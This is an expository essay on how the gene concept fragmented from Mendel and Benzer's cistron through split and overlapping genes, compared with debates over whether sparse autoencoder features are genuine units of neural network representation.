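# The fragmentation of the gene concept and the instability of features in neural network interpretability

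## Units of analysis in cells and in neural networks

The gene has been the basic unit of genetics for more than a century. The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word in 1909. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a much younger field, try to explain what neural networks do, including the language models behind chatbots, by examining the computations inside them. Their candidate for a basic unit is the feature, which is roughly a piece of information that the network represents internally, such as the fact that a passage is in French. Biologists found that the properties they had expected a gene to have together do not always occur together. Interpretability researchers now disagree over whether the features they find are part of the network or products of the method used to find them.

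Both cases raise the question of how a science can show that a unit it names existed before anyone looked for it with a particular method. Philosophers discuss this question under the heading of natural kinds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), a kind is natural if its members belong together because of how the world is structured, and not because of what people want or do. Samples of zinc form a natural kind, but culinary vegetables do not, because their grouping, though not random, follows the purposes of cooks. Jade is a more awkward example, because the name covers two distinct minerals, which shows that a word can be useful for a long time without picking out one kind of thing.

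One practical sign of a natural kind is that what we learn about one member helps us predict what others are like. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* contrasts gold, whose samples share an atomic structure, with "footwear under $100", a category that reflects a shopper's budget. A chemist who has tested one piece of gold knows a good deal about the next, but we can infer very little about other shoes from the price they share.

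Philosophers often describe natural classification with Plato's image of carving nature at its joints. Kendig (2023), in *Natural kinds*, points out that the image assumes that nature has joints. Conventionalists deny this and hold that people draw all the lines. John Dupré takes a position between the two, which he calls promiscuous realism. He argues that the world has so many real divisions that cross one another that different interests rightly lead to different classifications. For example, gardeners count calla lilies as lilies, while botanists place them outside the genus *Lilium*. On Dupré's view, both groupings follow real properties of the plants.

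### From DNA to protein

DNA is a long molecule of two strands that wind around each other. Each strand is a chain built from four chemical bases: adenine (A), cytosine (C), guanine (G) and thymine (T). An A on one strand always faces a T on the other, and a C always faces a G, so the sequence of either strand determines the sequence of the other. Each strand has a chemical direction, and the two run in opposite directions.

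A cell uses this sequence by copying parts of it. In transcription, an enzyme called RNA polymerase moves along a stretch of DNA and assembles a matching chain of RNA, a related molecule that has the base uracil (U) in place of T. Some RNA molecules have functions of their own in the cell. Others, called messenger RNAs, serve as templates for proteins, which are chains of smaller molecules called amino acids.

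Cells build proteins from messenger RNA in a process called translation. A large molecular machine, the ribosome, moves along the RNA and adds one amino acid to the growing chain for each group of three letters, called a codon. RNA has four letters, so there are 64 possible codons. In the standard code, 61 stand for amino acids and the other three (UAA, UAG and UGA) end the protein. Since there are only twenty standard amino acids, most have more than one codon. The usual start codon, AUG, also stands for the amino acid methionine.

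Nothing in the RNA separates one codon from the next, so the amino acids produced depend on where the ribosome starts reading. Read from the first letter, the sequence AUGGCAUGCUAA divides into AUG, GCA, UGC and UAA, which give methionine, alanine, cysteine and a stop. Read from the second letter, it divides into UGG, CAU and GCU, which give tryptophan, histidine and alanine. Read from the third, it divides into GGC, AUG and CUA, which give glycine, methionine and leucine. These three ways of dividing a sequence are its reading frames, and double-stranded DNA has six, three on each strand. An open reading frame is a run of codons from a start codon to a stop codon. If a mutation removes one letter from the middle of it, every codon after that point changes, but removing three neighbouring letters leaves the later codons unchanged.

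The codon is a well-founded unit because ribosomes move along messenger RNA three letters at a time, however biologists choose to describe the sequence. This is why losing one letter has different effects from losing three. The gene is less straightforward, even at this stage. The stretch of DNA that RNA polymerase copies into messenger RNA normally extends beyond the open reading frame on both sides, and either the whole copied stretch or the open reading frame alone could arguably be called "the gene".

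### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. Each layer in turn then transforms these lists. The list that the network computes at one layer for one token is called an activation. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, an old and small OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, an activation in the residual stream has 768 numbers.

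An activation of *n* numbers is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space of *n* dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of the *n* coordinates, and the dot product measures how far the arrow extends along it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues generally think of features as such directions in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A feature with direction *W*₁ and strength *x*₁ contributes *x*₁*W*₁ to the activation, and the contributions of all the features add up. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats this picture as an approximation that holds only in some settings.

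The most obvious candidate for a unit is the single neuron, or one coordinate of an activation. At some points in a network, individual coordinates are special because the network applies a nonlinear function to each of them separately. The residual stream has no such step, so one could rotate all its axes, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and have a model with different coordinates but exactly the same behaviour. There is therefore no more reason to treat a single coordinate of the residual stream as a unit than any other direction.

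Even neurons with a special standing can be poor units of analysis, because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that have no apparent connection. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that responds to images of both cats and cars, and *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that fire on "poetry" and "dice". Bereska and Gavves list several possible causes. The features may have perpendicular directions that are not aligned with the neuron axes. Noise in training, such as randomly switching off neurons, may spread one feature over many neurons. Or the network may be representing more features than it has dimensions.

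The superposition hypothesis holds that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost perpendicular. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially with *n*. Features represented this way interfere, since activity along one direction registers faintly along its neighbours. The interference is tolerable when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two interfering features are then seldom present together.

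Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a network small enough to draw. It had to squeeze five features into two dimensions and then recover them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Here *x* holds the strengths of the five features, *W* is a matrix whose five columns are their directions in the plane, *h* is the compressed vector of two numbers, and *x′* is the network's reconstruction of *x*. The vector *b* adds a constant to each output, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were often present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent nine times in ten, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 adds about 0.31 to the output for each of its two neighbours, and a negative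 constant followed by ReLU can reduce that to zero. A version of the network without ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions.

The experiment shows that superposition can occur, but the researchers generated its data from a known list of features, and nobody has such a list for a language model. Barez and colleagues therefore still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature. They also note that the usual tools for undoing superposition can find interpretable units where there is no superposition, so finding such units is weak evidence that a network represents its features in superposition.

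### The sparse autoencoder

The best known of these tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that an analyst trains on the activations of the first. It rebuilds each activation from a few entries of a large dictionary of directions. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. The encoder turns an activation into a list of strengths:

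$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The activation *x* has *n* numbers, and *f*(*x*) has *m* numbers, one for each dictionary entry, with *m* usually much larger than *n*. The matrix *W*<sub>enc</sub> has *m* rows and *n* columns, *b*<sub>enc</sub> is a list of *m* constants, and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which sets many of the strengths to exactly zero. The decoder then works back from the strengths to an activation:

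$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The matrix *W*<sub>dec</sub> has *n* rows and *m* columns. Each column is one direction of the dictionary, and the rebuilt activation *x̂* is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus the *n* constants in *b*<sub>dec</sub>. Training adjusts both matrices and both lists of constants so as to make the following loss small on average over a large body of text:

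$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert f(x)\rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squares of the *n* differences between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the strengths in *f*(*x*) multiplied by a number λ that the analyst sets. A larger λ gives fewer active entries and a worse reconstruction.

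Suppose, for example, that *x* is (2, 1) and that the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1), the last scaled to length one. The first two directions together reconstruct *x* perfectly with strengths 2 and 1, at a penalty of 3λ. The third reconstructs it perfectly alone with a strength of about 2.24, at a penalty of about 2.24λ. Both descriptions fit the data equally well, so the choice between them depends only on the penalty, which favours the one that uses a single direction.

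Analysts would ideally limit the number of active entries (L0), but they penalize the sum of strengths instead because it is easier to train with. An SAE can lower this penalty without changing anything else by shrinking all its strengths and lengthening its dictionary directions to match. Analysts prevent this by holding every direction at length one. Some newer designs drop the sum. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the *k* largest strengths for each activation and sets the rest to zero.

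Several settings come from the analyst, not from the model under study, including the dictionary size, *m*, and the sparsity, or how few entries are active at a time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) used eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries ranging from 768 entries, equal to the number of dimensions, to 98,304. In the largest, an average of about 44 entries were active at a time. For one small model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, He and colleagues trained SAEs with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 entries, and targeted both 80 and 160 active entries for each size.

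The analyst also picks a seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights of a training run. *SAE-RNA* (2025), for instance, which applies SAEs to a language model for RNA sequences, draws these weights using two common methods, Kaiming initialisation for the encoder and Xavier initialisation for the decoder. A different seed gives different weights from the same methods. Unlike with size or sparsity, there is no scientific reason to prefer one seed to another.

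### Features, latents and canonical units

No term in the loss measures whether a dictionary entry matches anything the language model uses, so it is important to distinguish latents from features. A latent is one entry of an SAE's dictionary, with its direction and its strength on a given input. Leask and colleagues define it as something the SAE has learned, rather than a feature of the data. A feature is the supposed unit of representation in the language model itself. Many papers use "feature" for both, and researchers give the word several meanings even when they apply it only to the model's own units.

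Training an SAE produces latents, but claiming that a model has a feature requires evidence. Barez and colleagues ask that a feature's activity predict the presence of a concept, and that raising or suppressing that activity change the model's behaviour in ways that involve the concept. A feature that meets both criteria may still not be the model's only representation of the concept. For example, researchers have found a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse a request, but the model may also represent refusal elsewhere and in other forms. Barez and colleagues therefore treat the existing methods as approximations shaped by the assumptions built into them.

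A stronger hope for SAEs was that a large enough dictionary would converge on *the* features of a model. Leask and colleagues describe this as a search for canonical units, and conclude that SAEs do not find them. A canonical set must be unique, with no equally good alternative; complete, with nothing missing that the model's computation relies on; and atomic, with no unit that breaks down into smaller ones.

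These requirements are stricter than those for a natural kind. Water is usually considered a natural kind, yet it consists of hydrogen and oxygen, so a natural unit need not be atomic. Zinc was just as real when chemists knew only half of the elements, so the set of known units need not be complete. If Dupré is right, the classification need not be unique either, because several classifications of the same things can each be faithful to them. A unique result also wouldn't prove that a unit is natural, since shoppers who sort the same shoes by price will all arrive at the same groups. An SAE could fail all three requirements and still have latents that correspond to something in the model, and experiments are needed to determine which latents do.

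## The classical gene and Benzer's division of it

Geneticists adopted the gene as a unit decades before they could examine one directly. They inferred it from crosses, breeding organisms that differed in a trait and counting the offspring that showed each form of it. Gregor Mendel, a friar in Moravia, published the model for this work in 1866. When he crossed two varieties of garden pea that differed in one characteristic, all the first-generation plants showed the same form, and the other form reappeared in about a quarter of the next generation. He attributed this ratio to hidden elements that parents pass on through their germ cells. In 1900 several botanists reported similar results and drew attention to his paper.

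Johannsen wanted a word for these elements that was free of any theory about what they were. In his 1909 definition, as translated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gene*, the term expresses only the idea that "something" in the gametes (egg and sperm cells) helps determine a property of the developing organism. His caution fitted his experiments with lines of self-fertilizing beans, where he found that seed size varied within a line because of the environment, while the differences between lines were stable. He therefore distinguished the genotype, which an organism inherits, from the phenotype, which a breeder can see and measure. A breeder can infer a gene only where a difference in genotype produces a difference in phenotype.

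### Maps and enzymes

Thomas Hunt Morgan and his students assigned genes to locations on chromosomes. In fruit flies, Morgan found characters that offspring inherited together more often than chance would predict, but not always. He explained this by crossing over. A fly has its chromosomes in pairs, one from each parent, and when a female makes eggs, the two members of a pair can swap matching stretches. A swap is more likely to separate two genes that lie far apart than two that lie close together, so how often two genes separate can be used to measure the distance between them.

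Suppose a female carries versions A and B of two genes on one chromosome, and a and b on its partner. Of 1,000 offspring, 950 inherit one of the original combinations (AB or ab) and 50 inherit a new one (Ab or aB). The recombination frequency is 50/1,000, or 5%. Geneticists count 1% as one map unit, so the two genes are 5 units apart. If a third gene recombines with the second in 3% of offspring and with the first in 8%, the second gene must lie in the middle, because 5 + 3 = 8. If the third gene instead recombines with the first in 2%, the third lies in the middle, because 2 + 3 = 5. Distances add up this way only when the genes are close together, because two crossovers between the same pair of genes can restore the original combination. Over longer distances, the frequency levels off at 50%, the same as for genes on different chromosomes.

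Alfred Sturtevant, one of Morgan's students, drew the first such map in 1913, for the fly's X chromosome. He inferred it from counts of offspring, and microscopy later supported the method. Portin and Wilkins (2017) recount in *The Evolving Definition of the Term “Gene”* that geneticists used X-rays to rearrange the order of genes on their maps and found corresponding changes in the chromosomes.

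In 1941, George Beadle and Edward Tatum connected genes to chemistry by growing the bread mould *Neurospora crassa* on media that provided or lacked certain substances. They looked for mutants with a defect in a known nutritional pathway. A cell makes a nutrient in a series of reactions, each of which depends on its own enzyme, a protein that speeds up that reaction. If a mutant grows only when given the product of a particular reaction, it has presumably lost the enzyme for that reaction. This work established the "one gene, one enzyme" hypothesis, according to which each gene is involved in making one specific enzyme.

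The classical gene was by now a unit in several senses. Parents transmitted it whole, mutation changed it, recombination separated it from its neighbours, and it had a function of its own. Geneticists believed that all these criteria identified the same thing, although Portin and Wilkins point out that there was no empirical evidence for this. The belief was reasonable while the data were coarse. If two mutations affected the same trait and never separated in a few thousand flies, a geneticist had little reason to think they had damaged different parts of one gene.

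### Early trouble

Geneticists soon found that many genes influence each trait and that most genes influence many traits. Someone who called a gene "a gene for white eyes" could therefore claim only that a difference in that gene makes a difference to eye colour. This idea outlasted the rest of the classical theory and is now called the instrumental gene.

Richard Goldschmidt drew a more radical conclusion from the position effect, the finding that a gene's effect can change with its position on the chromosome. In 1938 he argued for treating the chromosome as acting as a whole, rather than as a string of separate genes. The position effect does show that what a gene does depends on its surroundings, but not that the chromosome has no parts, since crossing over still separated the same genes at much the same rates.

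From 1940 onwards, geneticists also found cases in the fruit fly in which recombination divided what had seemed to be a single gene. These cases were hard to interpret, because anyone could argue that the two parts were neighbouring genes with similar effects. The geneticist Lewis Stadler addressed this difficulty in a 1954 paper, which Doermann (1971) quotes at length in *Bacteriophage T4 and Our Present Concept of the Gene*. Stadler defined the gene as the smallest segment that geneticists can show by experiment to be consistently associated with a specific genetic effect. He declined to call it indivisible, because no experiment can prove that further separation is impossible.

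Seymour Benzer, a physicist who had moved into biology, made the same point numerically in *Fine Structure of a Genetic Region in Bacteriophage* (1955). Finding no recombinants between two mutations in a finite number of offspring sets only an upper limit on the distance between them. If the true rate is one recombinant in 5,000, for instance, someone who examines 5,000 offspring will find no recombinants more than a third of the time. Benzer needed far more offspring than flies could supply and a quick way to find the rare recombinants among them.

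### Two tests on the same mutants

He found both in T4, a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. Viruses that infect bacteria are called bacteriophages, or phages. When phages multiply in a layer of bacteria, they burst the cells and leave a clear spot. Mutants called r mutants leave unusually large spots with sharp edges. Benzer noticed that the rII mutants, one group of these, multiply in a strain of *E. coli* called B but not in another called K, while normal phages multiply in both. So when an experimenter spreads an enormous number of phages on strain K, only the normal ones leave spots. Benzer could detect them at a proportion as low as one in 100 million.

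This gave him a sensitive test for recombination. He infected cells of strain B with two different rII mutants, let the phages multiply, and spread their offspring on strain K. Recombination can join the intact parts of both parents into a normal phage if the two mutations damage different places in the DNA, but not if the damage overlaps.

Benzer tested for function with the cis-trans test, also known as the complementation test, which E. B. Lewis had originated in fruit flies. He infected cells of strain K with two mutants at once and observed whether the cells burst. If each mutant has lost a different function, each can supply what the other lacks, and both multiply without needing to exchange any DNA. If both have lost the same function, neither can supply it. This arrangement, with the mutations on separate phages, is called *trans*. As a control, Benzer used the *cis* arrangement,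 with both mutations on one phage and a normal phage added. The cell then contains the same genetic material, distributed differently, so if it bursts in *cis* but not in *trans*, the two mutations must affect one function. With rII mutants, the cells always burst in the *cis* arrangement.

The following table shows invented results for four rII mutants, and we assume that each has a small change at a single point. A plus means that a pair of mutants multiplies in strain K as well as the control does, and a minus means that it does not.

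| | Mutant 1 | Mutant 2 | Mutant 3 | Mutant 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mutant 1** | − | + | − | + |
| **Mutant 2** | + | − | + | − |
| **Mutant 3** | − | + | − | + |
| **Mutant 4** | + | − | + | − |

Mutants 1 and 3 cannot multiply together, so they have both lost the same function, A. Mutants 2 and 4 cannot multiply together either, so they have both lost a function B. Mutants 1 and 3 can each multiply with either 2 or 4, so A and B are different functions. The four mutations therefore fall into two functional units, which Benzer called cistrons, after the test. A fifth mutant that could not multiply with any of the four would have to be defective in both A and B, since a mutant that had lost only A would multiply with mutants 2 and 4. Benzer found a few such mutants.

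Now suppose that we infect strain B with mutants 1 and 3 and that a few of their offspring grow on K. The two mutations must then be at different places, even though they are in the same cistron. Benzer (1959) describes a real case in *On the Topology of the Genetic Fine Structure*. When he infected strain K with the mutants r164 and r168, practically none of the cells burst, but the same two mutants produced normal recombinants in most of the strain B cells they infected together. He also infected K with r164 and r638, whose mutations are very close together but in different cistrons. The cells burst readily, but very few of them released any normal phages. Mutants can therefore complement each other without recombining, and vice versa.

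### A map inside the gene

Benzer also wanted to know how the parts of the rII region are connected. Distances were unreliable for this because recombination frequencies at this scale are not always additive, so he recorded only whether a pair of mutants produced any normal phages. He screened about 2,000 spontaneous mutants and kept 145 that never changed back to normal, since a mutant that changed back would look like a recombinant. Many of these had a long stretch of the region missing or altered, rather than a single point.

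Overlaps between long missing stretches give information about the order of the parts. Imagine a region with eight parts in a row, a to h. One mutant has lost a to c, another c to f, and another e to h. The second mutant overlaps both of the others, but they do not overlap each other. This could not happen if the parts were unconnected and each mutant lacked only one, because two mutants that lacked the same part as a third would also lack the same part as each other. If the region is a line and the mutants are listed by where their damage begins, each mutant overlaps an unbroken run of those after it.

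Benzer found an order of this kind for a family of 19 related mutants that he had crossed in every combination. He then worked out how likely random results were to fit a line. With *n* mutants there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, each with a yes or a no, so there are 2 to that power possible tables. Of these, *n*! fit a line in any given order, and there are *n*! orders to try. The probability is therefore at most

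$$\frac{(n!)^2}{2^{\,n(n-1)/2}}$$

For 19 mutants this is about 10<sup>−17</sup>. The figure rules out chance, but Benzer noted that it does not rule out every other shape as strongly. For example, a side branch could look like part of the line if every mutation that reached its base removed the whole branch. To exclude this, he needed mutations that reached only partway into a cistron. At first he had them only for A, but he reported three for B in a note added in proof.

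All 145 mutants fitted on a line. The mutants that the cis-trans test had assigned to A all lay on one side of a single dividing point, those assigned to B lay on the other, and those with both defects extended across it. This agreement is strong evidence that the cistrons are real segments of the virus's genetic material, because the cis-trans test uses no information about position and the recombination test uses none about function. However, the groups were probably cleaner because Benzer had excluded mutants that were seriously "leaky", meaning that they grew a little on strain K. He acknowledged that some leaky rII mutants complement each other only partially and are harder to assign.

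### The muton, the recon and the cistron

In 1957 Benzer replaced the single classical unit with three, each defined by an experimental operation. The muton is the smallest element that can produce a mutant when altered. The recon is the smallest element that recombination can exchange but not divide. The cistron is the segment that corresponds to one function in the cis-trans test.

Anfinsen (1959), in *The Substructure of Genes*, describes Benzer's estimate of how small a recon might be. If the phage has about 80,000 base pairs of DNA and its whole map is about 800 units long, one base pair corresponds to about 0.01 units. Some of the closest mutations on the map were about 0.02 units apart, which would be two base pairs. The muton was harder to measure. Given three mutations in a row, the distance between the outer two should exceed the sum of the two shorter distances by the length of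 the middle one. Anfinsen presents these calculations as speculative because they rest on assumed totals and on distances that do not add up exactly.

By 1961, according to Doermann, Benzer had assigned more than 2,400 mutants to 308 separable sites in the two cistrons. Some sites mutated far more often than others. One in B accounted for 517 of the roughly 1,600 spontaneous mutants and one in A for 292, together about half the total. Many other sites had only one or two mutants, which suggested that more sites remained to be found. If mutations fall at random on sites of equal mutability, the number of sites never hit is about the square of the number hit once, divided by twice the number hit twice. Benzer used a calculation of this type to estimate that at least 120 sites were still undiscovered, for a total of at least 428. The two cistrons together probably contained fewer than ten times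 that many base pairs.

Charles Yanofsky and his colleagues later established that the muton and the recon, the smallest units of mutation and recombination, each correspond to a single base pair. The cistron, the unit of function, is a run of hundreds of base pairs or more that determines the sequence of amino acids in one protein chain, so no single unit met all the criteria for the classical gene.

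A cistron can lose its independence when the DNA separating it from the next one is deleted. In 1961, Francis Crick, Leslie Barnett, Sydney Brenner and Richard Watts-Tobin used the B cistron to study how cells read DNA. They worked with mutations that add or remove one base and so shift the reading frame. Two shifts in the same direction left the phage defective, but three restored its function, which was evidence that codons have three bases. Shifts in A normally have no effect on B, so B must have its own starting point. The mutant r1589 lacks much of A and the beginning of B, including B's usual starting point, but can still carry out B's function. In this mutant, a frame shift in what is left of A destroys B's function and a second shift in the opposite direction restores it, so the remains of the two cistrons behave as one.

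Biologists kept the gene as the unit of function but stopped treating it as the unit of mutation and recombination. The terms "muton" and "recon" never caught on, but "cistron" did to some extent, and Crick's 1963 formula, "one cistron, one polypeptide" (protein chain), became a slogan. According to *The Concept of the Gene in Development and Evolution* (2000), James Watson's 1965 definition of the gene was equivalent to Benzer's cistron. The discovery of split genes then led Walter Gilbert to replace the cistron with the transcription unit in 1978.

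## Splicing, overlapping reading frames and regulatory elements

After Benzer, biologists could still think of a gene as one unbroken stretch of DNA with two definite ends and no overlap with other genes. Portin (2002), in *Historical Development of the Concept of the Gene*, calls this the neoclassical concept and dates its end to the 1970s. Evidence from bacteria and phages had supported it. According to *The discovery of archaea*, a historical review of anomalies in biology, researchers established in the 1960s that bacterial and phage messenger RNAs are colinear with their genes, meaning that the bases of the RNA follow the same order as those of the DNA, with no gaps.

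Animal cells keep their DNA in a nucleus, and some of the RNA there was up to ten times as long as the messenger RNA outside it. Experiments had shown that the long molecules were precursors of the short ones, but nobody knew how cells shortened them. A natural guess was that the cells trimmed the ends.

### Split genes

Two groups solved the puzzle in 1977 without setting out to. Both were studying adenovirus 2, a respiratory virus with about 35,000 base pairs of DNA. Human cells transcribe this DNA with their own RNA polymerase, so the virus is a simple model of how the cells handle their own genes.

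An RNA strand can pair with its DNA template. Paired strands look different from single ones under an electron microscope, so a photograph can show which stretch of DNA matches the RNA. Berget, Moore and Sharp (1977), in *Spliced segments at the 5' terminus of adenovirus 2 late mRNA*, used this method on the messenger RNA for hexon, the main protein of the adenovirus's shell. On a map that divides the viral genome into 100 units, the RNA matched the stretch from 51.7 to 61.3, but a short tail at each end was unpaired. The researchers could explain the tail at the far end, because cells add a run of As there after transcription, but they had not expected the one at the beginning, which was about 160 bases long.

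They checked whether the method itself had produced this tail. The tail also appeared with single-stranded DNA, where there was no second DNA strand to push the end of the RNA aside. Milder chemical conditions, which were less likely to separate a weakly paired end, made no difference. An enzyme that digests single-stranded RNA removed the tail, as expected if it consisted of RNA.

If the tail came from DNA farther to the left on the same strand, it would pair with that DNA in a fragment long enough to include it. The DNA in between would have nothing to pair with and would bulge out as a loop. Berget and her colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a longer DNA fragment that included the left half of the genome. At the beginning of the messenger they saw three loops, which in 24 molecules had average lengths of about 1,010, 2,350 and 8,060 bases. The tail therefore had to come from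 three separate places, at about 17, 20 and 27 units on the map. The DNA to the left of the first loop made up 16.8% of the genome, the loops 2.9%, 6.7% and 23.0%, and the short paired segments between them about 0.5%. These add up to about 50%, which agrees within measurement error with the 51.7 units at which the main part of the messenger begins.

Chow, Gelinas and colleagues (1977), in *An amazing sequence arrangement at the 5' ends of adenovirus 2*, independently found the same structure in a mixture of viral messengers rather than a single purified one. Eight kinds of messenger, whose main parts began at points from about 37 to 86 units, all started with the same leader of 150 to 200 bases, which came from positions 16.6, 19.6 and 26.6. The virus could still have had extra copies of the leader sequence next to each gene. To test this, they labelled DNA fragments containing parts of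 the leader and let them pair with the viral genome. The fragments paired only with the regions they had come from.

In *The Making of an mRNA*, the biologist Brenton Graveley (2014) explains why the paper's title contains the word "amazing". Researchers had studied genes almost entirely in bacteria and phages, and had no reason to expect gaps. They also could not easily have found the gaps by reading the DNA, because Frederick Sanger published his DNA sequencing method only that year.

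The photographs showed where the parts of the messenger RNA came from, but not how the cell joined them. RNA polymerase might have skipped from one place to the next, or the cell might have copied the whole region and then cut pieces out of the RNA. Berget and her colleagues thought the second more likely, because other researchers had found that the virus produces very long transcripts that begin in the left third of its genome and end near the right end. Later work confirmed this, and the process is now called splicing.

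Other groups soon found gaps in the genes of animals. Gilbert (1978), in *Why genes in pieces?*, suggested the names "introns" for the regions that drop out of the transcript and "exons" for those that remain. The spliceosome, a large complex of proteins and small RNAs, removes most introns. It binds to short sequences at both ends of the intron and to a point near the far end. It first cuts the RNA at the beginning of the intron and attaches the intron's loose end to the point near the far end, forming a loop with a tail. It then cuts at the far end, joins the exons on either side and releases the loop.

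The spliceosome must recognise where an intron begins and ends. Pierre Chambon and his colleagues compared several introns in 1978 and noticed that they began with GU and ended with AG. These pairs of letters can't mark a boundary on their own, because any given pair occurs by chance about once in 16 positions. According to the 2025 review *RNA splicing*, Steve Mount compared 139 introns in 1982 and found a longer typical sequence around the start, with CAG or AAG just before the cut and GUAAGU or GUGAGU just after it. Real introns match this sequence only approximately, and a mutation can weaken a site that cells normally use or create a new one.

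The number of introns varies greatly among eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus. Human genes have about eight on average, but some have none. The entire genome of *Encephalitozoon cuniculi*, a single-celled parasite, has only about 15. Introns are rare in bacterial genes.

Introns do not contribute to the protein, but a mutation in one can prevent a cell from making it. Bertil Daneholt gave the example of thalassaemia, an inherited anaemia, in his *Award ceremony speech* for the 1993 Nobel Prize, which Richard Roberts and Phillip Sharp shared for discovering split genes. Several of the mutations that cause thalassaemia lead to errors in splicing. A function therefore depends on more DNA than the sequence that specifies the amino acids.

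### Several products from one gene

Cells can also splice the same transcript in more than one way. An extreme example is the fruit fly gene *Dscam1*, which was originally called *Dscam* and which contributes to the wiring of the nervous system. *Quantitative Profiling of Drosophila melanogaster Dscam1 Isoforms Reveals No Changes in Splicing* counts 20 exons that always appear in the messenger and 95 that appear only in some messengers. The 95 fall into four clusters: 12 versions of exon 4, 48 of exon 6, 33 of exon 9 and two of exon 17. Each messenger contains exactly one version from each cluster, so the number of possible combinations is

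$$12 \times 48 \times 33 \times 2 = 38{,}016$$

The first three clusters specify parts of the protein outside the cell and give 19,008 combinations. The two versions of exon 17 specify the segment that anchors the protein in the cell membrane, and they double the total. Multiplying is correct only if the choice in one cluster does not restrict the choice in another, and *May the Odds Be Ever in Your Favor* reports that it does not. If each version of exon 4 always came with one particular version of exon 6, there would be only 12 × 33 × 2 = 792 combinations.

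The total also depends on what is counted. According to *Dscam1 in Pancrustacean Immunity*, flies transcribe only 47 of the 48 versions of exon 6, which would reduce the number to 37,224. *From Biomphalaria glabrata to Drosophila melanogaster and Anopheles gambiae* also counts variation in the part of the protein inside the cell and gets 152,064, exactly four times the usual figure. All of these numbers are much larger than the fly's total number of genes, of which about 14,000 code for proteins.

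Each neuron makes only 10 to 50 of these forms, according to *The modern expansion of Dscam1 isoform diversity in Drosophila* (2025). Each form binds strongly to copies of itself and weakly or not at all to the others. Two branches of the same neuron carry the same set, so they can recognise each other and grow apart, while branches of different neurons rarely match. Earlier experiments suggested that a fly needs about 5,000 possible forms for this to work, and more recent ones lowered the figure to about 2,000. For this purpose a fly needs a large enough variety of forms rather than any particular one, which makes it difficult to assign the function to a single protein.

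Most alternative splicing is much more modest, and some of it may have no function. The spliceosome makes mistakes, so a rare messenger RNA may be an error, but databases list such RNAs alongside the ones that cells depend on. To show that two spliced forms are both functional products of a gene, researchers need to test what happens when one of them is missing.

Alternative splicing can also complicate the cis-trans test. Suppose a gene has an exon C, which all its messenger RNAs contain, and two alternative exons, P and Q. The animal needs both resulting proteins, CP and CQ. If one chromosome has a mutation in P and its partner has a mutation in Q, the first still supplies CQ and the second still supplies CP. The animal is healthy, so by Benzer's criterion the mutations are in different cistrons. But a mutation in C removes both proteins, so it fails to complement a mutation in either P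 or Q. By this test, the gene contains two functional units that share C.

In trans-splicing, cells join pieces of separate RNA molecules. Graveley mentions the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which transcribes some groups of neighbouring genes as one long RNA. The worm cuts this RNA into separate messengers and attaches a short leader from another RNA molecule to each. Some messengers from the fruit fly gene *mod(mdg4)* combine RNA copied from both strands of the DNA. The fly makes these by joining two transcripts, since one polymerase cannot follow both strands at once. *On how to generalize species-specific conceptual schemes*, a paper on how to represent genomes in databases, notes that researchers have reported trans-splicing in humans too.

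RNA editing changes individual letters after transcription. The human gene *APOB* encodes a protein that carries fats in the blood. Liver cells translate the whole messenger RNA. In the small intestine, an enzyme changes one C in it to U, which turns the codon CAA, for the amino acid glutamine, into the stop codon UAA. Intestinal cells therefore make a protein less than half as long, though their DNA is the same. Editing is far more extensive in trypanosomes, a group of single-celled parasites. In some of their messenger RNAs, more than half of the letters are Us that the cell inserted after transcription, guided by small RNAs encoded elsewhere.

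Splicing thus broke the assumption that a gene is a single unbroken stretch of DNA whose sequence determines its product letter by letter. Gilbert's transcription unit dealt with the simplest cases, because a gene with introns is still continuous before splicing. It helps less with trans-splicing, where no single transcript contains all the parts.

### Overlapping genes

The second assumption had already failed in the phage ΦX174 before the discovery of splicing became public. This small virus infects *E. coli*, and its genome of 5,386 bases was the first DNA genome sequenced in full. If each base belonged to only one codon, the genome could hold at most 1,795 codons, fewer than the phage's known proteins required.

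Bart Barrell, Gillian Air and Clyde Hutchison discovered part of the explanation in 1976. Geneticists already knew from complementation tests that genes D and E of the phage ΦX174 had different functions. D's protein helps to assemble the shell of the virus, and E's protein bursts the host cell so that new viruses can escape. When the researchers sequenced gene D, they found the mutations that destroy E inside it. The same stretch of DNA encodes both proteins, but in different reading frames. With Benzer's rII mutants, the complementation test had agreed with the genetic map, since the two cistrons lay side by side. In ΦX174 the test still distinguishes two genes, but E lies entirely within D.

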